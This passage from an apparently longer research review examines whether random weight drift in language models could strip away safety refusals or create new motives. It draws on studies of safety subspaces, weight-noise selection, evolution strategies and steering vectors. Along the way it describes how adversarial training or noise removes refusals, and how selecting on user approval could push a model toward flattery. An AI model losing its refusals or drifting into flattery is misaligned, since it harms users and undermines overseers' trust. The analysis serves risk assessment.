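If safety had its own set of directions in weight space, drift could in principle change it without affecting anything else. Some evidence for this separation comes from a 2024 study by Wei and colleagues, cited by Springer and colleagues, in which removing a specific 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety, while removing a random 3% had a negligible effect.

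Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for a separate safety subspace in five Llama and Qwen models of up to seven billion weights and found none (*Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*). They took the change in weights that turns a base model into an aligned one and extracted the directions that account for most of it, which earlier defenses had treated as the safety directions. They then trained the aligned models on mathematics or on harmful answers and kept only the part of each update that lay in those directions.

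The directions captured the same share of the harmful update as of the mathematical one, whereas directions specific to safety should have captured more of the harmful one. Moving along them had a larger effect per unit of movement than moving along random directions, but it strengthened both mathematical ability and harmful behavior. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these are directions of general learning, along which almost any change has a large effect.

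In models trained on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples, deleting the part of the update in the supposed safety directions reduced both harmfulness and mathematical skill. Deleting the part in random directions reduced harmfulness about as fast, with less loss of mathematical skill.

They also compared the main directions of different updates directly. In the aligned models, the mathematics update overlapped more with the harmful-training update than the alignment update did, even though alignment and harmful training have opposite effects on safety. All the overlaps were above the level for random subspaces.

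The strength of this conclusion depends on what counts as distinct. Ponkshe and colleagues compared the directions that carry most of the movement, so they could have missed a narrow safety direction that carries little of it. Their test on activations, in which harmful and harmless prompts occupied overlapping subspaces, has a similar limit. Two groups of activations can spread over the same dimensions and still have different averages, and the refusal direction is a difference between averages. The result therefore does not contradict the finding that one direction can switch refusal on and off.

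Entanglement is also compatible with the first assumption of the curvature theory, because safety can be sensitive to only a few directions even if mathematics and language are sensitive to the same ones. Adversarial training would then remove refusals by moving the weights along a particular combination of these shared directions that leaves other abilities intact. Random noise is not aimed at such a combination, so its movement within the shared directions would disturb safety and competence together, as it seems to do in the Llama and Qwen models. If this is right, entanglement makes drift less likely to produce a coherent shift in the model's aims, because there is no separate set of directions that would change those aims without affecting its abilities.

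*When Safety Routing Breaks*, the September 2026 study of models that lose their safety after a few steps of harmless training, instead attributes the failure to routing in the late layers. This fits the earlier evidence that a model can recognize a request as harmful and still answer it. It would also reduce the need for a dedicated subspace, since a safeguard can fail when the connection between a signal and a response weakens, even if the signal survives.

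Routing helps explain how random drift could remove refusals, but not how it could create a new motive, which would need new connections that lead to the same goal from many different prompts. Adding noise to one group of layers at a time could test this account. If it is correct, noise in the late layers should remove refusals at a level that is too low to remove them when applied to other layers. Korznikov and colleagues found the opposite pattern with random activation vectors, which had little effect in late layers, but those vectors left the weights that do the routing unchanged.

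## Random weight changes that improve a model at a task

Adding random noise to a model's weights sometimes improves it at a particular task while leaving most benchmark scores about the same. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) report that such improvements are common near the weights of large pretrained models. This is the strongest evidence so far that random weight changes can produce organized behavior. If a random change can make a model better at mathematics, another might give it different aims.

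### How often noise raises a score

Gan and Isola define solution density as the chance that random noise raises a model's score by at least a chosen margin m:

δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m].

Here θ stands for the model's weights, s for its score on a task, and ε for independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ added to each weight. The experiments used σ = 0.005 and chat versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. Density rose with model size at every margin tested.

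With a margin of zero, density is the share of noisy versions that match or beat the original. On the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, this share rose from 0% in the smallest model to 64% in the largest, out of 500 noisy versions of each. On Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target, it rose from 8% to 60%.

A margin of zero is easy to meet, because about half of the versions would match or beat the original even if noise only moved the score up or down at random. The 64% therefore shows mainly that this much noise does little harm to the largest model's mathematics. The density at larger margins, such as five percentage points, is better evidence of improvement.

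### Specialists and lucky scores

A noisy version that improves at one task could be better in general or only at that task. Gan and Isola ranked 500 noisy versions of each model on seven tasks, including mathematics, programming, chemistry and putting the sentences of a story in order. They calculated spectral discordance, which is 1 minus the average correlation between the rankings for each pair of tasks. It is 0 if the rankings are identical and 1 if they are unrelated. Discordance rose with model size, and the versions that improved most at one task tended to get worse at others, so Gan and Isola conclude that these versions are specialists.

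Luck could also make the rankings on different tasks unrelated. If all versions were equally good and differed only in which questions they happened to get right, the best version on one task would be average on the next. Separating skill from luck requires testing the winners again on new questions.

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) ran this test with OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on Countdown in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*. The best noisy version beat the original by 11 points on the 200 questions used to choose it, but by only 2.4 points on new ones. Luck can easily account for the difference, because the best of several thousand random draws typically lies about 3.5 standard deviations above the average. If the versions' scores had a standard deviation of 3 points, the best would score about 10 points above the average by chance.

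### Why varied pretraining matters

Gan and Isola reproduced the effect in a much simpler network that predicts the next value of a curve from the preceding values. They trained one copy on a mixture of shapes, including straight lines, sine waves and square waves, trained another on straight lines only, and left a third untrained. They then made 1,000 noisy versions of each copy, with σ at 0.002, and had them continue a straight line.

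Noise this small hardly changed the untrained network's output. Larger noise changed it, but none of the noisy versions continued the line well. The network trained only on lines already continued them almost perfectly, and all its noisy versions performed about the same. Only the network trained on a mixture of shapes had noisy versions that varied usefully. The original often failed to identify the kind of curve from the short context, and different noisy versions tended to continue it as different kinds. The best five followed the line closely.

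In this experiment, noise only selects among behaviors the network has already learned. Language models learn from text by and about people with all sorts of aims, so the same account would predict that weights close to a large model's can produce many characters with different motives. Researchers can test this prediction.

### Perturb, select and vote

Gan and Isola built a training method from random noise. They made 5,000 versions of a model by adding noise to its weights, with σ at 0.001, 0.002 or 0.003, and scored each on 200 training examples. The best 50 each answered every new question, and the method returned their most common answer. On Countdown, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 10.8% to 63.6%. Across models and tasks, the method mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning with the same amount of computation. It failed with a GPT-2 model of about 0.1 billion weights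 and with models that had no pretraining.

Drift supplies only the first step of this method, the random weight changes. A drifting model is a single random version, with a 1 in 100 chance of being among the best 50 of 5,000. Even being among the best would hardly help OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. In another of Dufour and colleagues' tests on new Countdown questions, the original model scored 67.7%, randomly chosen noisy versions averaged 69.4%, and the selected versions averaged 69.7%. But a vote among 50 selected versions scored about 91% on the full test set.

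Taking a vote among many versions of a model can be much more accurate than using any one of them. Suppose each version gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. The most common answer among 50 independent versions is then right more than 99% of the time. A drifting model is only one version, so it doesn't gain accuracy this way.

Gan and Isola could put most of the benefit into a single model, but only by training it on the answers of the 50 models. This raised the GSM8K score of a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights from 58.8% to 74.9%, compared with 76.4% for the 50 models' vote.

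### How selection adds up over many rounds

Selection has a much larger effect when it is repeated. Evolution strategies are training methods that also begin by scoring randomly changed versions of a model, but they then combine all the scores to estimate which way to move the weights, take a step, and start again (*Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, 2026). *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) applied this method to all the weights of models with billions of parameters.

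The most favorable case for selection is a score that depends only on the projection onto one direction in weight space. With σ at 0.003, a single random version typically moves about 0.003 along that direction, forward or backward, and the best of 5,000 moves about 3.7 times as far, or 0.011. The shortest purposeful change that Chen and colleagues measured, from training on harmful requests, covered 0.071, so one round of selection would not move a model that far.

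Gan and Isola ran evolution strategies for 167 rounds, with 30 versions of the model per round and a learning rate of 0.0005. Suppose each step is the learning rate times the average of the 30 perturbations, weighted by their standardized scores. Each round then moves the model up to 0.0005 along the rewarded direction. Because these moves all go the same way, they add up to as much as 0.08. The random part of each step is about 0.00009 per weight. It adds up like a random walk, so it moves the model only 0.0012 along any direction fixed in advance. Selection therefore moves the model up to 70 times as far along the rewarded direction as drift does.

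Almost all of the movement is still random. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, random movement of 0.0012 per weight adds up to a total distance of about 46, more than 500 times the useful movement. The model still improves at the task, which supports the view that networks can move a long way in directions other than the rewarded one without much harm. But drift alone would not produce the improvement, because without the scores, the steps along the rewarded direction would cancel out.

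The random movement may make models forget earlier skills. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports that models trained this way on Countdown gradually lose an earlier skill. Their weights drifted about 1,000 times as far as those of models trained for the same number of steps with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. According to *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026), these results come from models with only 1 to 1.5 billion weights. Small models tolerate little noise in general, so larger ones might forget less.

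*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) disputes that the drift itself causes the forgetting. It finds that a small set of larger weight changes produces most of the effect on the task, while the rest contribute little once the random perturbations cancel out. The weights can therefore drift far across the whole model without changing its behavior widely. On either account, the reported side effect is a lost skill rather than a new aim.

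### Better formatting and persistent word preferences

Some of the gains come from formatting answers correctly. On GSM8K, a strict checker accepts an answer only if it comes after a certain marker. Gan and Isola broke down the gain from the 50-version vote in Qwen2.5-3B and found that 19.0 percentage points came from problems the original model had solved but formatted wrongly, and 12.3 points came from problems it had got wrong. Another 0.7% of answers went from right to wrong.

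These figures imply that the original model scored about 56%, but the main results list it at 79.8% on the same benchmark. The two analyses apparently used different scoring rules. A change in scoring alone can therefore raise a model's apparent score by more than 20 points.

Gan and Isola also considered whether developers had trained the models to hide some of their ability, which noise might then uncover. They think this is unlikely, because the method also improved the base version of OLMo-3-7B, whose training data and procedure are public.

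Dufour and colleagues reproduced the gains but questioned what they show about the weights. Adding noise to a single layer recovered much of the improvement, and adding it to just one component of the first layer recovered at least 85%. They then left all the weights unchanged and gave each version its own random number for every token in the vocabulary, which they added to that token's score at every step. This might make one version slightly more likely to write "so" instead of "therefore" in every answer. Selection and voting worked as before.

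The table compares this with adding noise to the weights of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, using 5,000 versions and a vote among 50 for each method. The last column involves no selection. The original model answers 50 times with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and the most common answer is used.

| Task | Original | Noise in the weights | Random token preferences | 50 ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
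| Countdown | 66.6% | 91.8% | 91.6% | 92.0% |
| GSM8K | 87.5% | 89.6% | 90.0% | 89.0% |
| Competition mathematics | 51.0% | 70.0% | 72.7% | 67.3% |
| Programming | 62.8% | 73.2% | 72.6% | 73.6% |
| Classifying chemical reactions | 28.6% | 42.6% | 39.8% | 36.3% |

Across four models and seven tasks, weight noise and token preferences differed significantly in only 6 of 28 cases, with three favoring each. The high scores after voting are therefore not evidence that noise produced specialists in math or programming. In this model, generating repeated answers and taking a vote explains most of the gain.

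Selection matters more in weaker models. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 24.9% on Countdown with a vote over ordinary answers, 33.2% with selected weight noise, and 40.4% with selected token preferences. Selection can work here because each version keeps the same perturbation from question to question, so its past score helps predict how well it will answer later ones. It would not work if the randomness were redrawn for every question. Errors in stored weights also persist, so selection could in principle act on drift too.

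Weight changes selected for raising a model's score may not give it a new skill. On the chemistry task, the original Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 6.3%, and both methods raised this to 31.9%. A program that always names the most common type of reaction would also score 31.9%. The selected models had a consistent new behavior that raised the score but required no chemistry.

Dufour and colleagues do not rule out useful structure in the weights, and they tested no language model with more than seven billion weights. Their explanation works best for small noise. At σ = 0.001, a linear approximation predicted 89.7% of the token choices that weight noise changed, but only 47% at 0.004 and 25% at 0.006. Gan and Isola measured solution density at 0.005, where noise also affects token scores in ways the linear approximation does not capture.

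### Why other studies found flat scores

These results seem to conflict with the flat regions that Chen and colleagues found around trained weights. Both teams added Gaussian noise of the same absolute size to every weight, so their noise levels are comparable. Gan and Isola chose their voters from models perturbed with noise of 0.001 to 0.003, which is at or just beyond the edge of the flat region in Qwen2.5-7B. But they measured density at 0.005, where that model had lost about half of its programming score.

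Differences between models explain much of the conflict. Larger Qwen2.5 models tolerate more noise, so a noise level of 0.005 is mild for the largest model, but at that level all the noisy versions of the smallest are worse than the original at school mathematics. Some of the rise in density with model size therefore reflects greater tolerance of noise rather than more specialists nearby.

The two teams also looked at different features of the scores. A curve of typical scores can stay flat while individual versions score a few points above or below it, and selection acts on those differences. Gan and Isola add that pretraining combines many tasks. The total can be flat around the trained weights even if the score on each task rises and falls there, because gains on some tasks offset losses on others.

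### How wide the target is

In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) explain why some random weight changes help by the size of the target. They trained one vector per layer and added it to that layer's activations on every input, much like a steering vector. Over 18 models and 17 tasks, this raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%, as much as an ordinary adapter did. They conclude that the models already had the ability and that adding a constant vector at each layer was enough to bring it out.

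They then measured how precise the push has to be for nine simple behaviors, such as answering in French or copying the input. At least 90% of the effect survived when they rotated the vectors by up to 34 degrees, and half survived up to 50 degrees. In one model, the range of vectors that worked grew during training, especially after instruction tuning. On this account, a random weight change improves a task if its push happens to fall within the range that works.

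To test this, Gröger and colleagues repeated the random search with 300 noisy versions of each model at each of several noise levels. They picked the 20 versions that scored best on 32 questions and tested them on 64 new questions. A version counted as an expert if it wrote fluently and beat the original model by at least 10 points. On GSM8K, they found experts in 12 of the 18 models. In Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3.5-9B, 87% of the top 20 were experts, so at least 5% of all the random versions were. In ten of the models, at most 3% of the top 20 were experts.

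The share was 25% in Qwen2.5-7B but 12% in the larger Qwen3.6-27B, even though Gröger and colleagues adjusted the noise to each model. Stronger models have less room to gain 10 points, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the result makes it harder to extrapolate Gan and Isola's trend to much larger models.

The search found experts more often when the target was wider, in 17% of the pairs of model and behavior with the widest targets and in none of those with the narrowest. But this is a correlation, and the GSM8K experts do not fit the explanation neatly. Their effect on the activations had a median cosine of 0.23 with the effect of the trained vectors, an angle of about 77 degrees, which is well beyond the 50 degrees at which the nine behaviors lost half of their effect. Some experts may succeed in another way, such as through better formatting.

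Gröger and colleagues also measured how consistent the effect of a random weight change is across inputs. They gave an adapter random weights and compared its effect on each input with its average effect. The mean cosine was 0.84 on the tasks and 0.66 on the nine behaviors, so even a random weight change acts largely like a single steering vector, at least on similar prompts. But the cosine between the random effect and the trained one was only 0.06 to 0.07. A coherent shift in motive would need a consistent push in the right direction, and random changes almost never have the right direction, even though they are often consistent.

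### From skills to character

The same search is the closest available test of whether random weight changes can produce a new character. Gröger and colleagues found no expert in any of the 18 models for answering in French, talking like a pirate or acting as a grumpy critic. Of the nine behaviors tested, these three also had the narrowest targets.

The search covered nearly 16,000 noisy versions, so if the models are similar, fewer than about 1 in 5,000 random changes produces any one of these characters. A version needed to gain only 0.10 on the scoring scale to count, roughly a quarter to a half of what the trained vectors achieved. The experts found for the nine behaviors used bullet points, copied the input or repeated it under a certain condition.

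This result counts against the possibility, mentioned by Gan and Isola, that personalities are densely packed around a large model's weights, but it does not rule out rarer ones. The search covered only three characters chosen in advance, while a drifting model could take on any of a great many. If 1,000 others each had a 1 in a million chance of appearing, random noise would produce one of them about once in 1,000 tries. Also, none of the three characters is a motive, and a lasting goal could be easier or harder to reach than a pirate accent.

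Neither Gan and Isola nor Dufour and colleagues tested whether their selected versions still refused harmful requests. In some models, weight noise removes refusal before it removes basic competence. Selection on mathematics would discard only the versions that can no longer calculate, so developers could end up with a capable model that no longer refuses. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* tracked only one earlier skill, so it could also have missed a change in refusal or character.

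Selection on a task would favor a new motive only if the motive raised the score. Otherwise, the motive would be no more likely to appear than without selection, as in the random walk that discards only incompetent versions. A flattering character might win more approval from users, so selection on approval could move a model steadily toward flattery over many rounds, even if each change to the weights were random. The accumulated change would then no longer be random drift.
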